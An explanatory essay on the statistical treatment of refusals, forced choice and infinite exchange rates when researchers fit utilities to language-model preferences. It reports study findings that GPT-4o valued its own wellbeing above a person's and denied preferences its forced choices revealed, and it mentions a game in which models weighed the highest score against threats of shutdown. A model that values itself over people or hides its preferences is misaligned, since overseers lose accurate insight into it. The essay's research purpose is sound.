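# Refusals and infinite exchange rates in measuring AI preferences: the statistical treatments

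## Background: from choices to utilities and exchange rates

Preference elicitation means working out what a chooser values from its choices. Psychologists and economists developed it for people, and researchers now apply it to language models. They describe two outcomes to the model, ask which it prefers, repeat this with many pairs, and fit a number, called a utility, to each outcome. Outcomes that the model picks more often get higher utilities. Researchers can then use the utilities to calculate exchange rates, such as how large a donation to charity makes up for one lie. Safety researchers use these figures to look for values that no developer intended, and economists use them to predict what a model will do when it spends other people's money.

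The method assumes that the chooser will pick one of the two outcomes, and that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. Language models often violate both assumptions. Some decline to pick either outcome, and some keep the same good no matter how much of the other the researcher offers. Statisticians have no settled way to count such replies, and different ways of counting can lead to quite different conclusions about what a model values, even from the same replies.

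### From answers to utilities

To compare outcomes A and B, researchers usually give a language model a forced choice, a question that tells it to answer only with one of the listed options ("Please respond with only A or B"). The model normally draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same question can get different replies. Researchers therefore ask it repeatedly. In *Utility Engineering*, for example, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked most questions ten times with the options in each order. If 15 of the 20 replies pick A, the choice frequency of A is 0.75.

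A random utility model infers utilities from choice frequencies by treating each option's utility as a fixed value plus random noise. Reusens, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, write this as U = V + ε, where V is the fixed value and ε is the noise. A is chosen over B when V(A) + ε(A) exceeds V(B) + ε(B), so the probability of choosing A depends on the gap between V(A) and V(B) and on the distribution of the noise.

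Two shapes are in common use. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) traces the current work on language models to Louis Thurstone's law of comparative judgment of 1927, and names Bradley and Terry's 1952 model for paired comparisons as a related approach. In Thurstone's model the noise is normal, the familiar bell curve. Each option has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the difference between two independent normal draws is itself normal, which gives

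P(A over B) = Φ( [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Economists call this a probit model. The Bradley-Terry formula is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[V(A) − V(B)]))

and economists know it as the binary logit. As *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) points out, it too follows from a random utility model. The noise in this case has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, and the difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve in the formula.

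In the logit model, a gap of 0 means a 50% chance of picking A, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 2 means 88% and a gap of 4 means 98%. The probit curve looks almost the same after rescaling, except far from the middle, where it approaches 0 and 1 faster. That difference rarely matters for everyday comparisons, but it can matter a good deal for an AI model that almost never accepts an offer.

Researchers fit the values by finding the set that makes the observed replies most probable. If the AI model picked A in y of n replies and the formula gives A a chance of p, the pair contributes y·ln p + (n − y)·ln(1 − p) to a total that the software maximises. For a single pair, the best logit gap is the logarithm of the observed odds, so 15 out of 20 gives ln(15/5), or about 1.1. For 20 out of 20, no finite gap is best, which is the simplest case of what statisticians call separation. With many pairs,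 each option has one value that must fit every comparison in which it appears. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no set of values fits well.

Fits on language models tend to be good by this standard. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted Thurstone utilities in 28 combinations of model and subject area, and all 28 passed a threshold of 85% accuracy on comparisons held back from the fit. It also reports a gap between the fitted utilities and how the models behave, so a good fit shows that one scale sums up the answers but is weaker evidence about behavior. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) forced a choice on every pair of items in four datasets and found that a mixture of several rankings predicted the answers better than a single scale with noise.

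The formulas use only the differences between values, so the zero point is arbitrary and researchers choose one that makes the values easy to interpret. *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, which had two models choose among twelve tasks, set the task "Do nothing" to zero. A negative rating then means that the model would rather do nothing than do the task. The unit is arbitrary in a subtler way, since it depends on the size of the noise in the choices.

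### What "noise" means for a single model

In studies of human choice, noise represents whatever the researcher cannot observe. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility* distinguishes two common sources of inconsistent answers. The person's utility may change with circumstances, or it may stay the same while the person makes a mistake in answering. Neither description fits a language model that gets the same prompt 20 times in separate sessions, because every run starts from the same software and the same text.

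Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, worked out what is left. Before each word, the model computes a score u for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The software divides the scores by a setting called temperature, τ, converts them to probabilities by the softmax rule

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ)

and draws one token. Buchanan and Foster proved that this is exactly the same as adding Gumbel noise, multiplied by τ, to every score and taking the highest total. For an answer of one token, then, the logit model describes the final step of the machinery, and the researcher sets the amount of noise. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read the scores directly and skip the sampling.

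A frequency of 50% means that the scores of the two labels are close together. At a temperature near zero, the model always picks the label with the higher score, however small its lead, so the frequencies no longer carry information about strength of preference. Repeating one prompt also measures only the randomness of sampling. Rewording the question can reverse the answer even when all 20 runs agree, so 20 identical replies are weaker evidence than agreement among 20 people. The logit formula is exact only for single-token answers. If the model writes out its reasoning first, sampling adds randomness at every token, and the formula is only an approximation.

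### How to read off an exchange rate

The exchange rate is the amount of one good at which a chooser is equally likely to take it or keep one unit of another good. In consumer theory the same point is a buyer's maximum willingness to pay, at which, as Reusens and colleagues note, buying and not buying are equally attractive. To find it, a researcher makes offers of different sizes, records how often the model accepts each one, and fits a curve. With money on a logarithmic scale the curve is

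P(accept x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[a + b·log₁₀ x]))

The fitted probability crosses one half where a + b·log₁₀ x = 0, so the exchange rate is 10^(−a/b). *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used the same ratio to find a "switch point" in a game where the highest-scoring move came with a threat to the model, such as shutdown, whose severity was set on a scale from 0 to 10.

*Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to money. Six models played assistants who accept or decline offers for a user, with rewards in 100 steps between €0.10 and €1,000. The paper defined the price of an inconvenience as the reward at which the chance of acceptance is one half. For an hour's extra wait, the price was €0.20 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, €5.32 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and €11.09 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prices were sensitive to wording.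 For Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, the price of the hour was €7.95 in the standard version, €31.98 when the appointment was with a family doctor, and €0.55 when the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

Exchange rates can also come from choices between options that differ in two respects at once, in which case the rate is a ratio of two fitted coefficients. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) uses this design to weigh two outcomes of a hospital emergency department against each other, and Buchanan and Foster use it to find how much expected return makes up for more risk in a portfolio. Doubling the temperature halves every coefficient in a logit model of one-token answers, which shrinks all the utility gaps but leaves the ratio of two coefficients unchanged. The exchange rate is therefore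 less sensitive to temperature than the utilities are, provided that the choice-probability curve crosses one half somewhere.

### Model T and Model N

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a researcher asks two invented models whether they would tell one lie in return for a donation to charity of $10, $100, $1,000, $10,000 or $100,000, with 20 runs per model at each amount. Lying is a natural example because models' answers about it have some link to their conduct. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), models whose fitted utilities favoured honest acts more strongly also lied less often, though the correlation was moderate.

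Model T trades. Its chance of accepting is logistic in the base-10 logarithm of the amount, with midpoint $1,000 and slope 2:

P(accept x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·[log₁₀ x − 3]))

Model N accepts 0 of 20 times at every amount.

| Donation | Model T: chance of accepting | Model T: expected acceptances in 20 | Model N: acceptances in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2% | 0.4 | 0 |
| $100 | 12% | 2.4 | 0 |
| $1,000 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
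| $10,000 | 88% | 17.6 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 98% | 19.6 | 0 |

For Model T the coefficients are a = −6 and b = 2, so −a/b is 3 and the exchange rate is 10³, or $1,000 per lie. Each tenfold increase in the donation multiplies the odds of acceptance by e², about 7.4. A researcher could estimate these figures roughly from only 100 replies.

The software finds no best curve for Model N, because any curve very close to zero over the whole range fits the replies almost perfectly, and a lower curve always fits slightly better. The midpoint could be $1 million or $10 billion, or there may be no amount at which Model N would lie. Real examples are easy to find. Mixtral turned down every reward that Cedro and colleagues offered for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, and they entered "> 10³" for it in their table of prices. Mikaelson and colleagues excluded cases from their regressions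 when the answers did not vary.

### Replies that break the standard fit

The fit requires every reply to be a choice, and an open refusal is the clearest exception. In *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked to pick between writing Holocaust denial and planning to fill schools with extremist propaganda, and replied "I won't work on either option". From here on, a refusal means any reply in which the model declines to choose any of the offered options. How often models refuse varies greatly with the subject. *Need or Reputation?* (2026), where models decided which of two people should get access to something, recorded 2,057 refusals to 307,200 prompts, less than 1%, and left them out of its regression. In the task study, by contrast, both models frequently refused to choose between tasks they disliked when they could answer in free text.

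Neutral answers such as "equal" or "it depends" need separate handling. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare values such as truthfulness and privacy in the abstract, and added "Equal Preference" and "Depends" to the permitted answers. Neutral answers made up 48.2% to 100% of the total, depending on the model. A researcher could enter "equal" as half a vote for each side, since it implies a utility gap of about zero. "It depends" can't be converted this way, because a model may have a firm preference in each situation it has in mind, and the question may not specify which situation applies. Mahajan and colleagues excluded both kinds of answer from their rankings, and concluded that future measurements should model neutrality explicitly instead of discarding it.

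Some output can't be read as a choice of "A" or "B". The softmax rule gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so a little always falls on other tokens. For most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested, these other tokens received under 5% of the probability, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B they received roughly a quarter. Some of them are formatting, such as an asterisk before the letter to make it bold. A reply that only breaks the answer format doesn't indicate reluctance, so researchers who count it as a refusal will overstate how often a model declines.

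Always picking the first option is harder to notice, because every reply looks valid. Buchanan and Foster offered models two identical portfolios and found that most picked the same letter nearly every time. Of the seven models whose internals they could inspect, all but Google's Gemma 4 leaned towards the first option. Asking in both orders and averaging turns this habit into a frequency of 50%. Mazeika and colleagues argue that the habit is how models express indifference when a prompt forces them to choose. In the lie example, a model that always picks the first option would accept 10 of 20 times at both $10 and $100,000. Its curve is a flat line at one half, so every amount qualifies as the exchange rate and the formula −a/b becomes zero divided by zero.

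### Refusing to answer and never trading

Refusing to answer and never trading are different problems. When a model refuses, the researcher does not know which option it would have taken. When a model never trades, meaning that it keeps the same good at every amount offered in the test, its choices are clear and only the exchange rate is missing. Either problem can occur alone. A model might refuse half the time at every amount and trade exactly as Model T does in the other half. Conversely, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes models that answer questions about which patient should receive a transplant but, unlike people, often will not let one attribute, such as a record of serious crimes, be outweighed by another, such as having children to support.

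Refusals and infinite exchange rates often occur together. Developers train models both to decline requests about lying, killing and helping with weapons and to hold firm on these subjects, so the questions that draw refusals tend to be ones where a model would reject every trade if it did answer. The answer format can also make the two hard to tell apart. A tally of "0 of 20 accepted" doesn't show whether Model N replied "no" 20 times or declined 20 times to discuss the matter, and if the only permitted answers are "yes" and "no", a "no" can mean either. Refusals can also make a finite exchange rate look infinite. If Model T refused to answer on exactly those runs in which it would otherwise have accepted, all its readable replies would be "no", and a researcher who dropped the refusals would mistake Model T for Model N.

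There are five views of how to count these replies. View one requires an answer and discards any reply that isn't one. View two counts refusal as a third option with its own utility, much as a market researcher counts customers who buy nothing, and may include an opt-out, a listed answer such as "neither". View three treats a refusal as a missing answer with a cause, and tries to correct for the possibility that the answer is missing because of what it would have been. Views four and five deal with never trading. On View four, Model N has a finite exchange rate above $100,000, beyond the tested range. On View five, it follows a rule that allows no trade-offs, such as a lexicographic rule, which compares the options on honesty first and considers the donation only to break a tie. Three questions divide the views. The first is whether forced answers show the same preferences as free ones. View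 one loses little if they do, but otherwise it measures something that forcing an answer created. The second is whether a refusal depends on the options or on the question. This matters most to View two, which assumes that refusal competes with the options on value, and to View three, which can correct for the cause of a refusal only if that cause is known. The third, which divides Views four and five, is whether data can ever distinguish a very high exchange rate from an infinite one.

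## View one: require an answer and discard the rest

View one treats a refusal as a failed measurement and fits utilities only to the replies that name one of the two options. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, is the best-known example, and later researchers have borrowed much of its procedure.

### Why force a choice?

The practical argument for forced choice is that it wastes very few questions. Twenty runs of an A-or-B question should produce 20 usable replies, whereas a model allowed to answer "it depends" may produce none. When Mahajan and colleagues permitted neutral answers, at least one of their 24 models gave only neutral answers. Supporters of View one also think forced choice can still show indifference, since a model with no preference should split its answers evenly.

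Forced choice also has a long history in economics. Mazeika and colleagues cite, among other precedents, the ultimatum game that Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze studied in 1982. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other must accept the split or reject it and leave both with nothing. Economists now give paired choices to language models as well as people. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories and choose which life they would prefer. GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

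The ultimatum game is only a partial precedent. Its rules let a player reject an offer, and the payoff for rejecting is known. An A-or-B question about two outcomes has no such option, so a model can reject both only by breaking the rules.

Another argument for requiring an answer is that forced choices can reveal preferences that a model denies. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's population to another when asked outright, although its forced choices imply that it values them very differently. They also have evidence that the forced answers are not arbitrary. In the conference version of the study, they fitted utilities to an artificial chooser that picked "A" or "B" at random. These utilities predicted 50.3% of its choices on new pairs, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o.

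The same team tested whether the utilities also predict free-text answers. They asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, and checked whether it chose the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. This supports View one, but models are unlikely to refuse a question about paintings, so the result is weak evidence about subjects such as lying or killing.

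### From 500 outcomes to one scale

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. They gave 23 models prompts that present two of these outcomes as observations about the world and force a choice with the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, too many to ask about 20 times each. The team therefore let the early answers determine the later questions:

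1. They drew a random set of pairs in which every outcome appears twice, collected the answers and fitted Thurstone utilities.
2. They looked for new pairs that were among the closest 10% in fitted utility and also among the 20% whose outcomes had so far appeared in the fewest comparisons. If too few pairs qualified, they relaxed both limits.
3. They asked about a batch of up to 500 such pairs, fitted the utilities again and repeated the search.

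The default budget is 2N·log₂N pairs for N outcomes. For 500 outcomes, this is 8,965 pairs, about 7% of all possible pairs, and requires roughly 179,000 replies per model. The software uses these replies to estimate 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. The team always tested the fit on randomly chosen pairs that it had held back.

Concentrating on close pairs is efficient because a 12 to 8 split gives more information about the distance between two outcomes than a 20 to 0 split, so the procedure seldom samples lopsided pairs. If a model prefers every outcome in one group to every outcome in another, the distance between the groups depends on a few one-sided comparisons, which is close to the separation problem with Model N.

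Because the comparisons form a network, the method also tolerates missing answers. Suppose a model refuses on all 20 runs to compare A with B, but readily compares each of them with C. The fit still assigns utilities to A and B, and therefore a preference between them. Under View one this is an advantage, because a refusal on one question doesn't prevent the researcher from building the scale. A critic could reply that the researcher has attributed to the model a judgment it declined to make.

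### From utilities to exchange rates

To compute exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues describe outcomes as amounts of a good, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country, and estimate a utility for each amount. They then fit a curve to each good X:

U(N) = a·ln N + b

Here N is the amount, a is the slope and b is the utility of a single unit. The logarithm means each doubling of N adds the same utility, so going from 10 lives to 20 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

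The exchange rate follows from setting two curves equal. If good 1 has slope a₁ and unit utility b₁, and good 2 has a₂ and b₂, then N₁ units of good 1 are worth

N₂ = exp( [a₁·ln N₁ + b₁ − b₂] / a₂ )

units of good 2. When the slopes are the same, this simplifies to a constant ratio, exp([b₁ − b₂]/a). When they differ, the ratio depends on the amount at which the comparison starts. The team combines comparisons in both directions so that the rate from good 1 to good 2 is the inverse of the rate back.

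The exchange rate is very sensitive to the slope, because the slope is in the denominator of an exponent. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 in unit utility gives an exchange rate of 10 to 1. With a slope of 0.1, the same gap gives about 99,000 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on quantity will therefore appear to have extreme exchange rates even if its unit utilities for the two goods are fairly close.

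The study's most widely discussed results came from this formula. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist life. They also found that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers never asked GPT-4o to make any of these trades at the stated rate. They calculated the rates from the curves, so errors in the curves would make the rates wrong too.

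### The 0.05 rule and goods that a model never trades

Because a logarithmic curve might fit some goods badly, the team drops any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05 and reports no exchange rate for it. An error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.22 units of utility. For comparison, GPT-4o's utilities for amounts of wellbeing ran from roughly −2 to 2.

This rule generally doesn't remove goods that a model never trades, because it checks whether the utilities of one good lie on a smooth curve, and never trading is a relation between two goods. To illustrate, we can compare three invented goods with an ordinary good, also invented, whose utilities are −2, −1.5, −1, −0.5 and 0 at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units.

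| Invented good | Utilities at the same five amounts | Mean squared error | Outcome under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: quantity makes no difference | −1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0 | Kept |
| Top: one unit beats any tested amount of the ordinary good | 3, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5 | 0 | Kept |
| Threshold: only 100 units or more matter | −1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.24 | Dropped |

No amount of the flat good makes up for 1,000 units of the ordinary one. The flat good's curve still fits perfectly, but the formula divides by its slope, which is zero. Real estimates contain some error, so the software would more likely produce a tiny slope and report an absurd rate. For example, a slope of 0.01 per tenfold increase would imply that 10⁵⁰ units of the flat good are worth 1,000 units of the ordinary one.

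The top good is more likely to mislead in practice because its exchange rate looks like a proper measurement. Extending the ordinary good's line to a utility of 3 gives a rate of 10 billion units for one unit of the top good. But the answers barely constrain the distance between the two goods' utilities. If every utility of the top good were higher by 1, the model would still choose it on practically all 20 runs against any tested amount of the ordinary good, but the rate would be a trillion. Part of the dispute between Views four and five is whether to trust a curve so far beyond the tested amounts.

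The 0.05 limit removes only the threshold good, which a model does trade, though in steps. An absolute rule and a rule with a threshold both depart from a smooth trade-off, and the limit catches only the second, which is the milder departure. The list of exchange rates also doesn't show that a good was removed. When a model rejected every offer, Cedro and colleagues printed "> 10³", so readers can see that a measurement took place and where it ended. If a good is missing from the list, readers can't tell whether it had a threshold, a noisy fit or some other problem.

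Mazeika and colleagues made a similar exclusion in the same study's test of patience. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and 0.5 to 30 times as much after a delay of up to 60 months, and used a logistic curve to find the later amount that was worth $1,000 now. They left models without consistent curves out of the main analysis. A model that always took the immediate $1,000 would have no finite point of indifference, so the most impatient models could be among those left out.

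In the version of their paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that deontological constraints, meaning rules that forbid an act whatever its consequences, can enter a utility function only "by contorting the utility representation with infinite values". They conclude that utilities are necessary but not sufficient for a full account of what a model values. This limitation matters a lot for exchange rates because the logarithmic curve cannot represent an infinite value.

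### Always "A" as a sign of indifference

View one holds that indifference shows up as an even split, so it must account for models that always pick the same letter. Mazeika and colleagues read this habit as indifference. In their main example, GPT-4o chooses between $3,000 and a car, and it answers "A" whichever option comes first. At $10,000 it picks the money in both orders, and at $1,000 it picks the car in both orders. The habit appears only when the two options are about equally good.

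The team fitted utilities for a wide range of models with and without averaging over both orders of the options, and found that averaging made the utilities markedly better at predicting held-out choices. Order effects were also rarer in more capable models.

The example is persuasive evidence that the habit doesn't wipe out preferences. The evidence that it signals indifference is weaker, because a plain bias towards one letter would produce the same pattern. Suppose that the label "A" adds a bonus c to the score of whichever option carries it, and that the car's utility exceeds the money's by d. Averaged over both orders, the chance of choosing the car is

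½·[ σ(d + c) + σ(d − c) ]

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. If c is 4 and d is 8, the model picks the car in both orders almost every time. If c is 4 and d is 1, it nearly always answers "A", and the average comes out at 52%. Without the bonus, a gap of 1 would have produced 73%. So the averaged answers would show near-indifference where the model in fact has a moderate preference.

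Averaging cancels much of a letter bias whatever its cause, so the better predictions that follow don't show which of the two explanations is right. In pairs where neither option reached 70%, GPT-4o tended to favour "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Each model leaned the same way across its uncertain pairs, which fits a simple bias rather well.

An even split could also reflect what Mazeika and colleagues call a "preferential gap", where the chooser neither prefers one option nor regards the two as equal. Someone who can't rank a career in law against a career in music may have such a gap. Forced choice has no separate code for this, so a gap appears in the data as indifference or an arbitrary preference. The team took rising confidence in forced answers as a sign that larger models have more complete preferences, but a prompt that requires an answer to every question is poorly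 suited to detecting gaps.

Small improvements can help distinguish indifference from a gap. If GPT-4o is truly indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should prefer $3,500 to the car. If it has a gap, the same uncertainty could persist over a wide range of amounts. The published example has only three amounts, so it doesn't show how wide that range is. MINT's *Do Models Have Coherent Values?* uses small improvements while keeping forced choice. It compares A, B and an improved version of A, called A⁺, and treats the option a model chooses more often as the one it values more. A model that ranks A⁺ above A, A above B, and B above A⁺ is incoherent. MINT found that language models still fall some way short of full coherence on this test.

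### What happens to the refusals

The easiest way to deal with refusals is to ask questions that don't provoke them. Mazeika has explained, in public replies to critics, that the team worded its questions about human lives to avoid refusals. Asking a model directly which nationality it prefers is likely to produce a refusal, so the team asked whether it would prefer that some number of people from one country, or some number from another, be saved from terminal illness. According to Mazeika, several phrasings of this question gave very similar results.

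Careful wording is better than deleting refusals afterwards because it leaves fewer gaps to explain, but it can change what the question measures. The model is asked which state of the world is preferable, and is not asked to do anything. A model could refuse to tell a lie for any donation and still judge that a world with one more lie and $100,000 more for charity is better. If so, Model N would look like Model T under this prompt. Supporters of View one could say that they have found the values behind a rule of conduct, but the rule is more useful for predicting whether the model will lie. The wording of the options can also shift the size of the exchange rates, which matters when checking whether forced and free answers agree.

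The questions about terminal illness included sums of money as a unit of comparison. Mazeika reports that nearly all the dollar outcomes ranked below the outcomes in which people were saved. This is reassuring, since a model that valued $30 above a life would be alarming. But because the money and the lives hardly overlapped in the ranking, the answers contain very little information about how many dollars a life is worth to the model. The ratios between lives in different countries don't have this problem, provided that the model sometimes prefers a larger group from one country and sometimes a larger group from the other.

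Some refusals will occur despite the wording, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many. In the NeurIPS version, they say they normalized the replies for each pair to get a distribution over the two outcomes, but they don't say what they did with replies that named neither. That choice can change the measured preference. Suppose a model picks A 12 times, never picks B and refuses 8 times. Dividing by the 12 readable replies gives A a frequency of 100%, while counting each refusal as half a vote for each side gives 80%. If the model refuses all 20 times, the first method divides zero by zero and the second gives 50%, which means perfect indifference.

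How much harm the first method does depends on why the model refuses. If Model T declined to answer on a random half of its runs at every donation, about 10 readable replies would remain at each amount. The estimated exchange rate would still centre on $1,000, but its margin of error would grow by about 40%, which more runs would fix. If Model T instead refused mainly when it would otherwise accept, the estimate would be biased, and more runs would not remove that bias. View three is meant to correct it.

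For the NeurIPS version, Mazeika and colleagues moved the full exchange-rate analysis from the main text to an appendix and left a short summary in its place. The method and the main figures are unchanged.

### How later work has used the method

Later in 2025, an independent replication tested newer models with similar questions about terminal illness. xAI's Grok 4 Fast valued people about equally across race and sex, while the other models did not. The results also depended on the names of the groups. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first among the immigration categories and "illegal aliens" second from last, although the two terms refer to the same people. It is hard to treat both results as the value the model puts on those people's lives.

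The largest ratio in that replication was about 7,000 to 1, between undocumented immigrants and officers of the US immigration enforcement agency. If the two groups' curves have the same slope, lowering it by 10% would raise the ratio to about 19,000. Refusals could also matter here, since developers have reason to train models not to rank lives by race or legal status. Once a researcher normalizes the replies, a frequency based on 20 answers looks the same as one based on two.

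*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) applies View one's rule explicitly. Each option gets a random letter as its label, and a reply counts only if it names one of the two letters. The researchers discarded all other replies as unreadable before counting wins, so they treated refusals the same as formatting errors. They also filtered human ratings of joke pairs, keeping only the ratings that picked a winner and dropping those marked "neither funnier".

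They did make one allowance for reluctance. *Multiple latent orderings* notes that models frequently refuse to choose in difficult ethical cases and may say that they are picking at random. The researchers therefore added a coin flip to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A over B) = α/2 + (1 − α)·σ(V(A) − V(B))

With probability α the model flips a fair coin, and otherwise it chooses according to its utilities. This correction is useful when a model never trades. If Model N flipped a coin on 40% of its runs, it would appear to accept the donation 20% of the time at every amount. Under the ordinary formula, that would look like a mild and oddly constant reluctance to lie. With α set to 0.4, the same data are compatible with a model that never accepts when it chooses according to its utilities.

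The coin flip covers only the reluctant replies that end in a letter, because outright refusals have already been discarded. The formula also uses the same α for every pair within any one ordering, so it would not fit a model that answered freely about two adults but picked at random whenever one of the potential victims was a child.

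## View two: count refusal as a third option

Under view two, declining is a choice like any other. If a model won't pick between two harmful tasks, the natural reading is that it would rather refuse than do either.

In market research, forcing people to choose between two overpriced phones shows which one they prefer. But a sales forecast based on their answers would be too high, because it would count people who would buy neither phone as buyers.

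### A utility for declining

The standard formula is the multinomial logit, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. With R for refusing, it gives

P(A) = exp(V(A)) / [exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)) + exp(V(R))]

and P(B) and P(R) have the same denominator. Suppose A has a utility of 1, B has 0 and refusing has 1. The three exponentials are 2.72, 1 and 2.72, so the model picks A on 42% of runs, picks B on 16% and refuses on 42%. In a forced choice, the same utilities would give A 73% and B 27%.

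Dividing P(A) by P(B) cancels the denominator and leaves exp(V(A) − V(B)), which is 2.72 whether or not the model can refuse. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options don't depend on the other options available. When it holds, dropping refusals doesn't distort the comparison between A and B. If the utility of refusing rose to 3, the model would refuse on 84% of runs, and 20 runs would yield only about three readable replies. On average, those replies would still favour A by 73 to 27.

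Even then, the refusals contain information that the readable replies lack. Forced choices depend only on the gap between the utilities of A and B, so utilities of 1 and 0 produce the same answers as utilities of −3 and −4. If refusing has a utility of 0, the model would refuse on 21% of runs with the first pair and 94% with the second, because it finds both options in the second pair unacceptable.

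A third option also makes an exchange rate easier to misread. Suppose Model T, the invented model that trades lies for donations, can now accept, say "no" or refuse to answer, and that "no" and refusing both have a utility of 0. Its exchange rate is still $1,000, the donation at which it is as likely to accept as to say "no". But the donation must reach about $2,200 before Model T accepts half the time, because acceptances must then be as common as "no" answers and refusals combined.

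### When a refusal replaces one of the answers

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is hard to believe when refusing closely resembles one of the options. The textbook example is a commuter who chooses between a car and a red bus. A new blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one will mostly attract red bus riders, but the multinomial logit predicts that it will draw the same proportion of car drivers as of red bus riders. In the lie example, "no" and a refusal to answer are like the two buses, since either way Model T tells no lie and the charity gets no donation.

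A nested logit relaxes the assumption by putting similar options in a group, or nest, and letting their noise be correlated. With "no" (N) and refusing (R) in one nest, the formulas are

I = ln[ exp(V(N)/λ) + exp(V(R)/λ) ]

P(accept) = exp(V(accept)) / [ exp(V(accept)) + exp(λ·I) ]

and the remaining probability is split between N and R in proportion to exp(V(N)/λ) and exp(V(R)/λ). The parameter λ runs from 0 to 1. At 1 the formulas reduce to the multinomial logit, and near 0 the two options in the nest are almost duplicates.

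The table shows Model T at a donation of $1,000, where all three utilities are 0 and a forced choice would give 50% acceptance. The last column gives the exchange rate that a researcher would estimate from the full range of donations after dropping the refusals.

| λ | Accept | "No" | Refuse | Acceptances among readable replies | Estimated exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% | $1,000 |
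| 0.5 | 41% | 29% | 29% | 59% | about $670 |
| near 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 67% | about $450 |

When refusals mostly replace "no", dropping them makes Model T look readier to lie than it is.

The result depends on which options share a nest. A researcher could instead group A with B and leave refusing outside, as if the model first decided whether to answer and then what to pick. With this grouping, the odds between A and B don't depend on the refusals, so dropping the refusals is harmless again. This structure seems reasonable for two tasks that a model dislikes for similar reasons, but much less so for a yes-or-no question about lying.

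The researcher can't work out λ from three-option replies to the lie question alone, no matter how many donation amounts they try. A model with λ = 0.5 and an exchange rate of $1,000 produces the same share of each reply at every amount as a model with λ = 1 and an exchange rate of about $670. To tell the two models apart, the researcher also needs forced answers to the same questions.

### How economists offer a way out

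The simplest design adds "neither" or "none of these" to the list of options. *The "No-Choice" Alternative in Conjoint Choice Experiments* (Haaijer, Kamakura and Wedel, 2001) examines how to represent this answer in the formula. A conjoint experiment describes each product by its attributes, such as brand and price, and estimates a utility for each attribute. "None" has no attributes, so a researcher might enter a row of zeros. But if price enters the formula as a number, a zero makes "none" look like a free product. The paper shows that this can distort the estimates, and that giving "none" its own constant solves the problem. The same mistake is easy to make with Model T. Zeros for a refusal would mean no lie and no donation, which is also how the researcher would code "no", so the model would have to give both answers the same utility.

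A status quo option states what happens if the chooser takes neither offer. An environmental economist might offer a household two plans for cleaning a river, each with a tax increase, and a third option of leaving the river as it is at no cost. Because the household knows what the third option involves, the economist can work out how much the household would pay for a cleaner river. People sometimes stay with the status quo out of habit or because they distrust the survey, and the fitted constant includes those reasons too. For a language model, "neither" can be vague. It could mean that nobody does the task or that somebody else does it, and that difference should matter to a model that objects to the task's effects.

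Dual response combines forced choice with an opt-out by asking the respondent to pick A or B, and then whether they would really take it. Brazell, Diener, Karniouchina and colleagues (2006), in *The No-Choice Option and Dual Response Choice Designs*, used simulations to show that this format can give more precise estimates when people decline often. It does so because it records a choice between A and B even when the respondent wants neither. In the earlier example with 84% refusals, 20 runs would produce 20 forced answers instead of about three.

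The two answers together also test independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the same draw of noise produces both answers, and the utilities are again 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for refusing. The multinomial logit then predicts that the model will turn down its own pick 42% of the time, whether it picked A or B. If refusals cluster after one of the two picks, independence fails. In the lie example with λ near 0, almost every refusal would follow a "no".

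If this test puts both questions to a language model in one conversation, the model reads its first answer before giving the second and may stick to it to stay consistent. Asking the questions in separate sessions avoids this but removes the link between the two answers. The design also assumes that adding or removing an option leaves the model's preferences unchanged, which is an empirical question.

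### "Do nothing" as the zero point

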